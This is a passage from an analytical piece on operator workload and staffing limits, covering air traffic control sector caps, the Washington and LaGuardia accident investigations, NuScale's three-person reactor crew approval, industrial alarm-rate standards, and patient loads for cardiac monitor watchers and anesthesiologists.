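An hourly limit doesn't control when flights arrive within the hour. If flights entered at random, the sector that averages seven aircraft at a time would hold ten or more about 17% of the time, even if its hourly total never exceeded the limit.

The Maastricht center, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of northwestern Europe, uses several limits at once to deal with this. Senger, a controller there, described them in a 2013 article, *The Luxembourg high*. One limits how many flights can enter a sector in an hour, and another, the sustained value, limits how many can enter in any 20-minute period. The center also counts the aircraft in the sector each minute and sets a peak value for that count. Traffic may rise above the sustained value for up to five minutes, but it should not exceed the peak.

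When an overload looks likely, a supervisor and a traffic-flow specialist go through the list of expected flights. They consider how many will climb or descend, whether the traffic will bunch in one part of the sector, and whether the military has activities planned. They may then keep a few short flights out of the sector by assigning them lower altitudes. This often avoids a broader restriction that would delay many other flights for hours.

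Experts set the figures for a new sector partly by comparing it with existing ones. The center then opens the sector with limits at 75% of those figures and adjusts the limits as controllers report back. When the Luxembourg High sector opened on April 4, 2013, its limits were 45 flights an hour and a peak of nine. Controllers soon said they could take more. The restrictions were also only delaying some of the traffic, which bunched up at the end of each restricted period. A week after opening, the center raised the limits to 55 an hour and a peak of 14.

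Controllers later became worried about flights descending toward Paris, and the center took the sector out of use while it investigated. There had been little sign of the problem in the first week's reports. Such feedback can show whether controllers can manage the usual traffic, but a week may be too short for difficult combinations of traffic to occur.

### One controller, two jobs: the Washington collision

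In a control tower, someone also has to decide from hour to hour how to divide the work. The January 2025 collision near Reagan Washington National Airport shows what can happen when nobody revisits that decision. One controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters, an arrangement called combined positions. National Transportation Safety Board investigators later reconstructed his workload from radar and radio recordings for their final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

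| Time before the collision | Airplanes | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3½ minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 1½ minutes | 7 | 5 | 12 |

When the number of aircraft first peaked at ten, the controller felt overwhelmed and considered asking for a second controller to take the helicopters, but then one left and he carried on. He had privately decided to ask for help if two more helicopters came. The table suggests that this rule did not protect him because most of the increase in the final minutes came from airplanes, while the number of helicopters only returned to its earlier peak of five.

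His radio transmissions also increased, from about 4.5 a minute to about 7.7 in the last three minutes. One inbound airliner called at the same moment as a helicopter. Another helicopter partly drowned out its second call, and it got through on its third, about a minute and a half after the first. The controller was talking to that crew when the aircraft collided.

He spent 49% of the last 18 minutes speaking or listening on the radio, and 60% of the last two. On CAPAN's scale, these are medium and heavy loads respectively, both below overload. His full score would have been higher, because CAPAN also counts time for tasks such as searching for conflicts. But CAPAN measures load over an hour, so a two-minute surge barely changes the total. A limit on the number of aircraft at any one moment would have been more useful for a tower.

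The tower's software sounded a conflict alert 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller should have given both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a turn or climb. Instead, he checked with the helicopter crew again and told them to pass behind the jet. Homendy explains that this took less mental effort than composing a full alert, when he had little attention to spare. She also cites a study in which experienced tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to notice various abnormal events. Wilson (2026), who led the human-performance investigation, raises the concern in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that controllers had become desensitized to the airport's frequent alerts.

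### Why nobody split the job

Three certified controllers and a trainee were on break in the building and could have taken over the helicopters. Under the tower's written procedures, a separate controller "should normally" handle helicopters on weekdays between 10 a.m. and 9:30 p.m., and the collision happened on a Wednesday at 8:48 p.m. But the positions had been combined since 3:40 p.m., and the tower had separated them for only about 1 hour and 20 minutes that day.

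The rule had weakened over time. Soper (2026), who led the air traffic control investigation, traces the change in a presentation with the same title as Wilson's. Under the 2016 wording, the helicopter position "must be open" during set hours. By 2023, the wording was that supervisors "must normally" keep it separate, and by 2024 that they "should normally" do so. In June 2023, the tower also stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the positions, and a year later it dropped the requirement to record a reason. As a result, investigators could not establish why an earlier supervisor had combined the positions that afternoon.

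The procedures told supervisors to consider the weather, staffing, special flights and the volume of traffic, but the list gave no number at which they had to separate the jobs. The supervisor on duty saw no need to separate them. He recalled that the controller had been dealing with "one helicopter at a time", but the recordings show between three and five in the last 20 minutes. He rated the complexity of the traffic 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. The controller rated it 3 or 4, and his assistant rated it 4.

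By then, the supervisor had worked in the tower for over four hours, almost two and a half of them in the supervisor's position. Under the controllers' union agreement, controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but the agreement does not cover people doing supervisory duties. The Board concluded that his long stint and his complacency probably made him less alert. It cites a 1989 simulation by Thackray and Touchstone in which people took longer to notice complex events, such as two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude, after more than 90 minutes on task. Nobody measured his alertness, though, and the Board inferred it partly from what he failed to notice. A rested supervisor who considered the arrangement normal might also have left it unchanged.

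Combining the positions also added to the assistant controller's load, because she had to monitor both radio frequencies. She normally coordinated traffic flow and was working this position to stay qualified on it. She had spent a little over an hour and a half in it during the previous month. The Board found that she should have been watching the aircraft in the last two minutes and left her notes about the helicopters until later. If the positions had been separate, she and the main controller would have watched seven airplanes, and another controller would have watched the five helicopters.

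### The case for combined positions

When one controller handles airplanes and another handles helicopters, they have to consult each other whenever the two kinds of traffic might meet. One controller told investigators that he preferred to combine the positions when there were few helicopters, because it removed this "back and forth" and helped him build a bigger picture of the traffic. Another also saw the benefit of less coordination, but said that separate positions provided an extra set of eyes, reduced radio congestion and made a sudden influx of helicopters easier to handle. A third warned that combining the positions forced a controller to keep dividing attention between airplanes and helicopters.

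These views are compatible. Coordination takes time even when traffic is light, so one person may well do better than two on a quiet evening. As traffic grows, the benefit of sharing it comes to outweigh the time spent coordinating. Switching from one controller to two early enough is difficult. At Washington, the total rose from 8 to 12 in about five and a half minutes, and a controller called back from a break would have needed some of that time to reach the tower and learn the situation.

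A rule that required splitting the job at ten aircraft would have applied 13 minutes before the collision. That threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and on many other evenings it might have added coordination for no benefit. But the rule would not have depended on a busy controller admitting he needed help or a tired supervisor noticing that he did.

Splitting the job might not have prevented the accident. The Board concluded that traffic volume and complexity called for separate positions, but it said only that the helicopter crew "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory" if a separate controller had handled helicopters.

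### The other causes

The Board put most of the blame elsewhere. The probable cause in the NTSB's summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. The FAA had not regularly reviewed the route or acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. After a near-collision in the same place in 2013, a group of tower staff proposed moving or removing the route, but the FAA did neither.

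The Board also blamed the system's heavy reliance on visual separation, in which pilots who say they can see another aircraft become responsible for avoiding it. A former tower manager estimated that controllers relied on it for helicopters "99% of the time". Visual separation reduced the controllers' workload, so one person could handle more aircraft, but it moved the work to crews who might be looking at the wrong lights in the dark. The helicopter's two pilots shared that task and still did not avoid the jet. They were also flying above the route's 200-foot maximum altitude, because the Army had not made sure that its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

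Traffic volume was a contributing factor. Scheduled flights at the airport were limited to 67 takeoffs and landings an hour, but Soper reports that airlines grouped their slots into particular half hours, and that the actual number sometimes reached 80 or more. A limit for each clock hour allows this because airlines can put most of one hour's flights into its second half and most of the next hour's into its first half. The 60 minutes spanning those two halves can then exceed the limit even though neither clock hour does. LaGuardia Airport in New York allocates its slots in half-hour blocks, and the Board recommended the same for Washington.

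The Board recommended that the FAA limit how long supervisors can work without relief and give them a tool for assessing risk as conditions change. It also recommended that every tower log when and why it combines another position with the main runway position, and that controllers receive yearly training in spotting threats and errors early. None of the Board's 33 recommendations to the FAA sets a maximum number of aircraft for one controller.

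The limit on supervisors' hours has the firmest support, because controllers already have such a limit. A risk tool could help a supervisor notice when darkness, steady helicopter traffic and closely spaced arrivals coincide, as they did that night. But a supervisor has to think to use it, and this one believed the evening was normal. A tool that prompted him at a set traffic level would depend less on his alertness. A log wouldn't reduce anyone's workload by itself, but managers could have learned from it that the exception to their rule had become routine.

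### Two controllers and an emergency: LaGuardia

At 11:37 p.m. on March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died and 39 other people were injured, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, and its findings are preliminary.

Two controllers were in the tower, as scheduled for that shift. One handled the runways and nearby airspace. The other was in charge of the tower and also gave departing flights their clearances. KEYT reports that a United Airlines flight on the other side of the airport had twice abandoned its takeoff and declared an emergency because of an odor that was making flight attendants ill. While the controller in charge coordinated the response, the runway controller also took over the ground frequency, and so was directing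 both aircraft in the air and vehicles on the ground.

The timeline in CBS News' *Firefighter in deadly LaGuardia Airport runway crash heard "stop" message* shows how quickly the two jobs came into conflict. The controller cleared the jet to land at 11:35:07. Less than two minutes later, the fire truck's convoy asked to cross the same runway, and he gave permission when the jet was about a quarter of a mile away. Within about 20 seconds he was telling the truck to stop. After the crash, he told another pilot that he had been dealing with an emergency earlier and had "messed up".

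Two controllers may be enough for the usual late-night traffic, but the emergency occupied one of them and sent seven vehicles across the airfield, leaving fewer staff to handle more work. A staffing ratio based on average traffic doesn't account for such an event. Two days after the crash, Michigan Public (2026) reported that Homendy had said it was often standard for two controllers to cover several jobs on the midnight shift, and had questioned whether this made sense in airspace as busy as LaGuardia's.

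As in Washington, other safeguards failed. The airport's surface-warning system gave no alert, because the emergency vehicles had no transponders and it could not track them reliably. A firefighter in the truck heard the first call to stop but did not know whom the controller was addressing. A simultaneous transmission had blocked an earlier call to the tower from another vehicle.

In August 2026, a government official said that two other controllers had left the tower about an hour early on the night of the crash and could lose their jobs (Funk, 2026, *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early*). Larson, Robbins and Rose (2026), in *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers*, report that controllers call this practice the "early shove". Whether the departures affected staffing at 11:37 p.m. depends on when the two were due to finish. If their shifts had ended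 by then, the tower had as many controllers as the FAA had planned, and the problem was the planned staffing level. KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash* reported in late August that the Board was unlikely to publish its final report for another six months.

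## How many reactors and alarms can one control-room crew handle?

US rules have traditionally tied the size of a nuclear control-room crew to the number of reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who can also direct the work. The regulation 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets the minimum number of each per shift and requires a licensed operator at the controls of every reactor that contains fuel.

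The rule was a problem for NuScale Power, a US company that designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a review of the design, explains that the rule would have required up to 12 operators at the controls. The rule's table of minimum crews also did not cover more than two reactors in one room. In 2015 NuScale proposed six licensed operators for all 12 reactors, and later reduced that to three. The NRC accepted both figures after simulator tests.

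### Why so few people might be enough

An operator at every reactor makes sense if any reactor might need quick action. NuScale designed its reactors to shut down and cool themselves. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, notes that nobody has to intervene for 72 hours in any accident the design must withstand. If 72 hours is the neglect time and each reactor then needs an hour of attention, the fan-out equation gives 73 reactors per operator.

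The 72 hours apply only to safety in those accidents. Operators also have to start reactors, adjust their output and deal with faults. NuScale's risk analysis identified two important human actions in rarer accidents, when several safety systems fail together. Both involve adding water, either to the reactor or to the vessel around it. Operators have about 90 minutes in the most urgent case (NuScale Power, 2021), and one person can do the job from the control room.

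### Six people for 12 reactors

NuScale based its initial crew size of six largely on existing plants. The crew had a shift manager in overall charge, a control room supervisor, three reactor operators and a shift technical advisor, who gives independent engineering advice when something goes wrong. The company also studied a Canadian plant that runs four reactors from one room. Its analysis of the operators' tasks gave it no reason to change the number, so it used the simulator tests to check the crew size it had already chosen, not to find the point at which a crew would fail.

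In August 2016, two crews each worked through three scenarios in a simulator of the 12-reactor control room. In one, safety systems failed and the crew had to add water to prevent damage to the core. Another disturbed several reactors at once, as a power cut or the failure of a shared system might. The third centered on widespread automation failures. NuScale added events to each scenario to raise the workload.

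To pass, a crew had to finish its tasks on time, keep track of the plant and avoid excessive workload. The time limits came from the risk analysis, industry standards, reporting rules and expert judgment. During each scenario, the operators rated their workload on the NASA-TLX scale and answered questions about the state of the plant to test their situation awareness.

The workload standard was the weakest of the three. The NRC treated ratings from 75 to 100 as undesirable and ratings above 100 as unacceptable. These thresholds come from Defense Department criteria for the share of time an operator is busy, which can exceed 100% when there is more work than time. But NASA-TLX ratings run only from 0 to 100, so no rating could have been unacceptable. NuScale also identified ratings that were high for a particular person and looked into the causes, which was more useful.

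Both crews completed every task. In one scenario, one participant's workload reached the undesirable range, but this did not affect the tasks. NuScale later revised its risk analysis and shortened the time available for the two important actions, but the crews' times from the test still met its criteria. NRC staff watched one of the two weeks of testing and judged the results acceptable.

A longer program followed, with seven weeks of normal, abnormal and emergency scenarios. Overall workload was very low, and the operators scored 94% for situation awareness. They missed a few tasks, none of them necessary for safety. After reviewing these results, NuScale tried a smaller crew.

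### Cutting the crew to three

In May 2019, two crews of three worked through three new scenarios. In each crew, one person served as both shift manager and control room supervisor, the other two worked the controls, and there was no shift technical advisor. In the first scenario, the core was damaged whatever the crew did. The second combined a severe accident in one reactor with problems in another. In the third, one event affected every reactor and the crew had to shut them down by hand, though without time pressure.

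| | Six operators, 2016 | Three operators, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 6 | 6 |
| Tasks | All completed | All but one completed |
| Average situation awareness score | 93% | 97% |
| Highest workload rating | Between 75 and 100 | 80 |

The crew put aside the unfinished task, which was administrative and had no time limit, to deal with a fault. A supervisor gave the workload rating of 80, which measured frustration, in the scenario that nobody could win. Average ratings for the three jobs were only 13, 18 and 21.

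These scores do not show that three people did better than six, because the scenarios and the operators' training differed. The 2016 crews had what the NRC called a minimal amount of training. The 2019 participants had already spent 260 hours in the classroom and 120 in the simulator for the longer program, and practiced for another 30 hours before the test.

During that preparation, the three-person crews ran the scenarios from 2016, which allowed a closer comparison. They finished every timed task within the limit, and their average workload and situation awareness were similar to those of the six-person crews. If a fixed amount of work were divided among the crew, halving its size should have noticeably raised each person's workload. The larger crews may have had a lot of spare capacity, or the extra training may have made up the difference. The participants could also have seen the scenarios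 beforehand, because NuScale had not kept them secure, although both NuScale and the NRC thought this unlikely.

### What the NRC approved

In May 2021 the NRC approved three licensed operators as a minimum crew for up to 12 NuScale reactors. A future plant owner would still have to request an exemption from the staffing rules, but could use the approval as a technical basis if the plant kept the features that had made a small crew plausible.

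The safety case for the accidents that the design must withstand must not rely on any operator action. In rarer accidents, there must be no more than two important human actions, both easy to recognize and simple enough for one person in the control room. The screens must monitor the main safety functions, show trends for every reactor and link alarms directly to the right procedures. Other staff must support the crew by directing refueling, fighting fires, contacting outside agencies and helping manage maintenance. An owner who changes any of this must reassess the workload. The NRC considered these conditions important partly because the simulator modeled 50-megawatt reactors and NuScale was already planning more powerful ones.

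The approved minimum also allows fewer than three people in the control room. A senior operator must always be there, with a second licensed operator at the controls, but the third can be anywhere on site. After an unexpected absence, the crew may fall below the minimum for up to two hours. In the tests, all three operators were in the room from the start of every scenario. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale Power replied that the two people present could begin stabilizing the reactors and that other work could wait. This is probably true of the accidents NuScale analyzed, but nobody tested it with a two-person crew.

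The decision to drop the shift technical advisor was a bigger break with past practice. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had required the position to help crews recognize and diagnose unusual events. According to the NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), every operating power reactor in the United States still had one on shift that year, although a senior operator could fill the role.

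NuScale identified 27 tasks that the advisor performed. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the supervisor already had, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were administrative. The new displays also tracked safety functions automatically, a job that took up much of the advisor's time during an emergency in older plants. The NRC agreed that the second senior operator could give the supervisor independent advice. But the second senior operator also helps run the reactors, while a dedicated advisor has no controls to work and can concentrate on what the crew may have misunderstood.

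The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed that three people were enough, but called the plan a "major departure" that could set a strong precedent. It recommended adding independent engineering expertise during the first startup, until operators had experience running several reactors together. It also warned that operators could become overconfident in the computer interface, and wanted training to include confusing partial failures as well as complete ones. A screen that shows 11 reactors correctly and one incorrectly may be harder to recognize as faulty than a blank screen.

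### What six trials can show

Six trials without a serious failure are too few to rule out uncommon failures. If crews had a one in ten chance of failing each scenario, they would still succeed six times in a row 53% of the time. With 95% confidence, six successes rule out only failure rates above about 39%. Even that limit is optimistic, because it assumes the trials were independent. Each crew took part in three of them, and a crew that works well together will probably do well in all three.

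NuScale also had a commercial interest in the result and ran the tests itself. In 2016 it chose former nuclear operators who had worked at NuScale in some capacity and knew the design. In 2019 it added an independent observer and used scenarios the participants had not seen, and the NRC later reviewed video recordings of every trial. These precautions make it less likely that the company misreported what happened, but they do less to show that the crews were typical. A plant that runs day and night for decades will sometimes have operators who are tired, inexperienced or new to working together.

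Long, quiet shifts are even harder to test. The NRC acknowledged that demanding scenarios could not fully show whether the crew would have too little to do, so it used evidence from the longer program, in which operators performed well despite their low workload. But people in a simulator have good reason to expect something to go wrong, while an operator on a real night shift may wait months for a serious fault. The NRC answered that alarms would alert the crew and that the plant would remain safe even if they responded slowly.

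The tests do support the narrower conclusion that three well-trained people were able to use this control room to manage difficult events in several reactors when the reactors' safety depended very little on the crew. This would not justify putting three people in charge of 12 conventional reactors, whose operators may have to act quickly in an accident.

### Newer rules without a fixed number

The NRC has since written this case-by-case approach into a general rule. Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The law firm K&L Gates says Part 53 lets applicants base their staffing on analysis, while similar plans under the older rules would require exemptions.

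The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* gives no number of operators per reactor. Each applicant must submit a staffing plan for NRC approval. If the plant's safety depends partly on its operators, human-factors analyses must support the proposed numbers and qualifications.

Every plan must also explain how the shift will get engineering help in a situation that its training and procedures do not cover. Whoever provides that help must know the plant and have either a relevant degree or a professional engineer's license. This preserves the expertise of the shift technical advisor but apparently allows that person to be elsewhere. A remote engineer can answer questions but is less likely to notice a mistake that the crew has missed.

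Part 53 has looser staffing rules for plants that can handle accidents without human help. To qualify under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant must meet its safety standards without relying on any human action, and no credible human error may disable the features that protect it. Its owner then needs enough licensed operators to monitor the reactors continually and ensure that someone is always responsible for them. NuScale's design with the two important human actions might not qualify, even though the NRC had accepted a crew of three for it.

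Another NRC proposal could allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet of reactors, Power Magazine reports. The NRC proposed the rule, Part 57, on May 1, 2026, for microreactors and other designs whose accidents would have limited consequences, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. The rule also opens the way to remote and autonomous operation. Reactors at separate sites would be less likely to suffer the same local power cut or storm, but a communications failure could cut the operator off from all of them at once.

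### Counting alarms instead of reactors

Refineries, chemical plants and many power stations instead count how many alarms reach one operator in a given time. The best-known figures come from EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in Britain in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat a long-term average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, as very likely to be acceptable. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about twice that rate. EEMUA 191 treats more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable.

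One of the accidents behind this guidance was an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. In the 11 minutes before it, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which was too fast for them to read them all, let alone work out which ones mattered.

Engineers commonly define an alarm flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes for one operator. ISA-18.2 recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time. Floods need a separate limit because a daily average does not control short peaks. An operator who received 150 alarms in one hour and none in the other 23 would still meet the daily target.

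The figures are rules of thumb from industrial experience and don't account for how long each alarm takes to handle. If an alarm arrives every ten minutes, an operator who needs one minute for each is busy 10% of the time, while one who needs eight minutes is busy 80% of the time. In the second case, the simple queueing formula gives an average wait of 32 minutes before the operator starts on an alarm. A plant with slow, complicated faults therefore needs a lower alarm limit than one where most alarms call for a single adjustment.

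Dividing an alarm limit by a plant's average alarm rate per reactor gives a limit on the number of reactors per operator. With a limit of six alarms an hour, an operator could supervise 12 reactors if each produced one alarm every two hours, but only two if each produced three an hour. Repairing faulty sensors and removing unnecessary alarms could therefore let one operator supervise more reactors without making the job harder. But these rates are averages, and a power cut that set off just one alarm in each of 12 reactors would still cause an alarm flood.

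An alarm count within the limit can also be misleading. Managers may have switched off alarms that operators need, or most of the alarms may be useless. The hospital's heart-monitor watchers each received about seven alerts an hour, which is between the acceptable and maximum rates for an industrial operator. But they dismissed most of those alerts, and by the industrial definition an alarm should require the operator to act.

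## How many patients can one monitor watcher or anesthesiologist cover?

American nurses have reported that each heart-monitor watcher covers an average of 29 patients, with answers ranging from 4 to 80. An anesthesiologist who oversees several operations at once usually covers no more than four. This difference makes sense because a watcher has to spot and report a problem, while an anesthesiologist may have to treat it.

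Neither number came from safety research. Technology, rather than human limits, determined how many patients a watcher had, according to a grant description on Grantome, a database of research funding. The limit of four operations comes from a payment rule.

A patient count can also leave out the watcher's other work. Sandau and Funk note that in some smaller hospitals, intensive-care nurses watch other units' monitors while caring for their own critically ill patients. Such a nurse may be busier with 10 screens than a full-time watcher is with 40.

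### One cardiac arrest among up to 48 patients

The grant paid for a randomized trial, reported in *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015). Forty-two technicians and nurses from heart units worked at a laboratory version of a monitoring station. Each person watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours while writing up events and making phone calls, as monitor watchers normally do. The screens showed recordings from real patients, plus one simulated patient who went into ventricular fibrillation. In this condition the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes without treatment.

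The more patients people monitored, the longer they took to report the emergency and the worse they did at their other tasks. People with 48 patients missed the researchers' 20-second target for reporting the emergency significantly more often than any other group.

Sandau and Funk cite the trial as evidence that monitoring more than 40 patients significantly delays the detection of serious rhythms. The trial is weaker evidence that 40 is safe. Response times increased with load across the whole trial, and the sharp difference at 48 patients depends partly on the choice of a 20-second response goal. The groups of eight or nine people, like NuScale's six simulator trials, are also too small to rule out uncommon failures.

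The laboratory test was easier than hospital work in several ways. Many watchers work 12-hour shifts, three times as long as the test. The participants knew that researchers were studying them and could guess that an emergency was coming, whereas in the hospital described earlier, no suspected lethal alert led to a resuscitation call for two months. Ventricular fibrillation looks very different from a normal rhythm, but there is no obvious moment to act when a heart slows gradually. The test also had only one planned emergency, so participants didn't have to choose which of two emergencies to handle first.

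On the other hand, real watchers know their own equipment and may have learned what is normal for each patient. The comparison between loads is more reliable than the times themselves because everyone in the trial worked under the same conditions.

### What watchers miss with 36 patients

A more recent simulation, *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring* (Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), tested a wider range of alerts. Twelve technicians each monitored 36 patients across three screens for one hour. They recognized urgent alerts in 9 seconds, and the next two levels in 35 and 39 seconds. Alerts at these three levels came with a sound. Advisory alerts, the lowest level, appeared only on the screen, and the technicians took 13 minutes to recognize them.

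Overall, the technicians responded correctly 52% of the time. Their d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well people tell real signals from everything else, was 0.477, where zero means guessing. If half of all events were real, a person with that score and no bias toward either answer would be right about 59% of the time. The technicians were biased toward not responding, which is sensible in a job where most alerts turn out to be unimportant, but it leads people to miss some that matter.

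Performance did not decline during the hour, although the technicians' average workload rating rose from 38 out of 100 before the task to 64 after it. An hour is too short to rule out a decline over a full shift. Every technician monitored 36 patients, so the study can't show whether 20 would have been better.

It does show why a limit based only on cardiac arrests could be too high. With 36 patients, these technicians reacted to the most urgent alerts within seconds but were slow to notice quieter ones. To catch patients who are starting to get worse, a hospital may need to give each watcher fewer patients or add sounds to the alerts that matter, but adding sounds to all of them would make alarm fatigue worse.

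### From the watcher to the bedside

The American Heart Association recommends that hospitals detect and treat ventricular fibrillation within three minutes. If a watcher reports it in 20 seconds, a nurse has two minutes and 40 seconds to get the message, reach the patient and deliver a shock. When the watcher is that fast, an unanswered phone can delay the shock more than a few extra patients on the watcher's screen would.

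The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Safety Stories* describes a case in which remote watchers identified an emergency, could not quickly reach the nurses by phone, and ran to the unit to alert them. They could not have done this from another building.

Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, simulated emergencies in six units at three hospitals. They timed monitor watchers in 62 simulations and patient-care units in 128. Units responded faster when the monitoring station was on the same unit, and when the watcher called an intermediary, who then alerted a nurse, instead of calling the nurse directly.

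The second result is surprising, because an extra person should add a delay. One possible explanation is that an intermediary can look for whoever is free. Suppose each nurse is too busy to answer half the time, independently of the others. A watcher who calls one particular nurse gets an answer 50% of the time, while an intermediary who can turn to any of four nurses finds at least one free 94% of the time. The advantage would shrink in a crisis that kept all four busy. With only six units in the study, those with intermediaries may also have been better organized in other ways.

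Hospitals can provide a similar backup through their calling procedures. If a technician at Cleveland Clinic gets no answer, the call goes to the charge nurse, who runs the unit during the shift, and then to the nurse manager. Sandau and Funk recommend having a way to alert an emergency team when the patient's nurse is unavailable. They describe a policy for Veterans Health Administration hospitals that requires nurses to respond immediately to urgent calls from monitoring staff. Some hospitals give nurses two-way voice badges, but these can distract nurses and patients, so Sandau and Funk suggest using them only for life-threatening rhythms or unanswered calls.

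Monitoring can also change what bedside staff do. The woman whose nurse was busy when the technician called had been on the unit for about six hours when the nurse came to check her vital signs and found no pulse. Sandau and Funk warn that doctors and nurses may treat a monitor as a substitute for visiting the patient or as a solution to short staffing. If nurses visit less often because someone is watching the screens, a missed call does more harm.

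### Cleveland Clinic's central unit

Cleveland Clinic, a hospital system in Ohio, runs one of the best-documented central monitoring units. When it published its first results, each technician watched up to 48 patients, and lead technicians supervised the others and helped interpret rhythms (Medical Xpress, 2016). People in the laboratory trial missed the 20-second goal most often at this load.

Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* covers the first 13 months of centralized monitoring, starting in March 2014. The unit monitored 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about 17 a day to each. Emergency teams went to 3,243 patients. In 979 of these cases, the patient's heart rate or rhythm had changed within the previous hour, and the technicians had accurately notified staff in 772 of them (79%).

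These figures show that the unit caught most of the events it could have caught, but they don't show whether 48 patients per technician was the right number. Every technician worked under the same limit, and the clinic introduced stricter criteria for monitoring at the same time, which cut the number of low-risk patients on monitors by 15.5%. There were 126 cardiac arrests in the 13 months before the change and 122 in the 13 months after, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Chance could also hide a modest real effect in either direction.

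The clinic also highlights a comparison that exaggerates the benefit of early calls, though the calls may well have saved lives. When technicians had called the emergency team directly before the arrest, 25 of 27 patients (93%) were successfully resuscitated, which the clinic compares with a national survival rate of about 24% for cardiac arrests in hospital. But the 93% counts patients whose circulation returned, and some people regain a pulse but die before leaving the hospital. Help was also already on its way to the 27 patients.

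It is hard to prove that monitor watchers improve patients' outcomes. Relias Media's *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?* describes an older study in a 26-bed heart unit that compared nine months with a nurse watching the monitors to nine months without one. Each period included about 1,200 patients, but too few died or had arrests to show a difference. If an event normally affected one patient in 200, a watcher who prevented half of these events would reduce the count from six to three, a difference that chance often produces.

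### Filtering out most of the patients

Cleveland Clinic later doubled the number of patients per technician, according to The Hospitalist. Daniel Cantillon, the doctor in charge of the unit, says in Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring* that about a dozen technicians cover 1,100 to 1,200 patients at a time, or nearly 100 each.

They can do this because software selects which patients they look at. It gives each patient a risk score with three parts. The first is the reason for monitoring, since the clinic knows how often patients in each category have a cardiac event. The second is any change in heart rate, blood pressure, breathing or blood oxygen from the patient's own recent average. The third is the ordinary alarms from the monitors, which the clinic weights according to medical evidence. When the total passes a threshold,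 the patient's tile on the screen turns red. The technician then opens it, checks the heart tracing, chart and test results, and decides whether to call.

Cantillon estimates that between a third and a half of patients with red tiles need some action, such as a new medication or a move to a different level of care. In traditional systems, he says, more than 99% of alarms need no action. The unit was identifying about 80% of deteriorating patients in advance, compared with 79% in its first results, even though each technician had roughly twice as many patients. Similarly, operators in the drone study described earlier had struggled with five drones but could monitor ten once the screen marked abnormal values.

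The 80% is the clinic's own estimate, and the clinic may not have calculated both figures the same way. By that estimate, about one deteriorating patient in five still got no early warning. A technician who has 100 patients and looks closely at only a few is unlikely to pay much attention to a patient whose tile never turns red. Giving each technician fewer patients would do little for that patient unless the technicians used the spare time to check patients whose tiles weren't red.

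The ratio of 100 patients per technician therefore depends on the filter and on the staff at the hospitals, because Cantillon describes the central unit's work as secondary monitoring. A hospital that copied the ratio without the software and the bedside staff would give each technician twice the load that caused problems in the laboratory. In a filtered system, limiting red tiles per hour would protect technicians' attention better than limiting the number of patients. The hospital would also need to check regularly which patients the software had missed.

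### Anesthesiologists who cover several operations

In many US operating rooms, a nurse anesthetist or another trained clinician stays with the patient throughout the operation, while an anesthesiologist covers several rooms. The anesthesiologist helps at the riskiest moments, such as putting the patient to sleep, and returns if something goes wrong. The largest study of how many rooms one anesthesiologist can safely cover is *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022). It included 578,815 adults who had major surgery (other than heart surgery) at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017.

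The number of rooms an anesthesiologist covers often changes during an operation, so the researchers used anesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate a time-weighted average. Suppose an operation lasts two hours. The anesthesiologist covers only that room for the first 30 minutes, two rooms for the next hour, and four for the last 30 minutes. The average is (1 × 30 + 2 × 60 + 4 × 30) ÷ 120, or 2.25 rooms.

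The researchers then matched patients so that the groups were similar in health, type of surgery and hospital. They counted the patients who died within 30 days or had a major heart, lung, digestive, urinary, bleeding or infectious complication.

| Average number of overlapping operations | Patients | Died or had a major complication | Extra cases compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | – |
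| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | About 1 in 530 |
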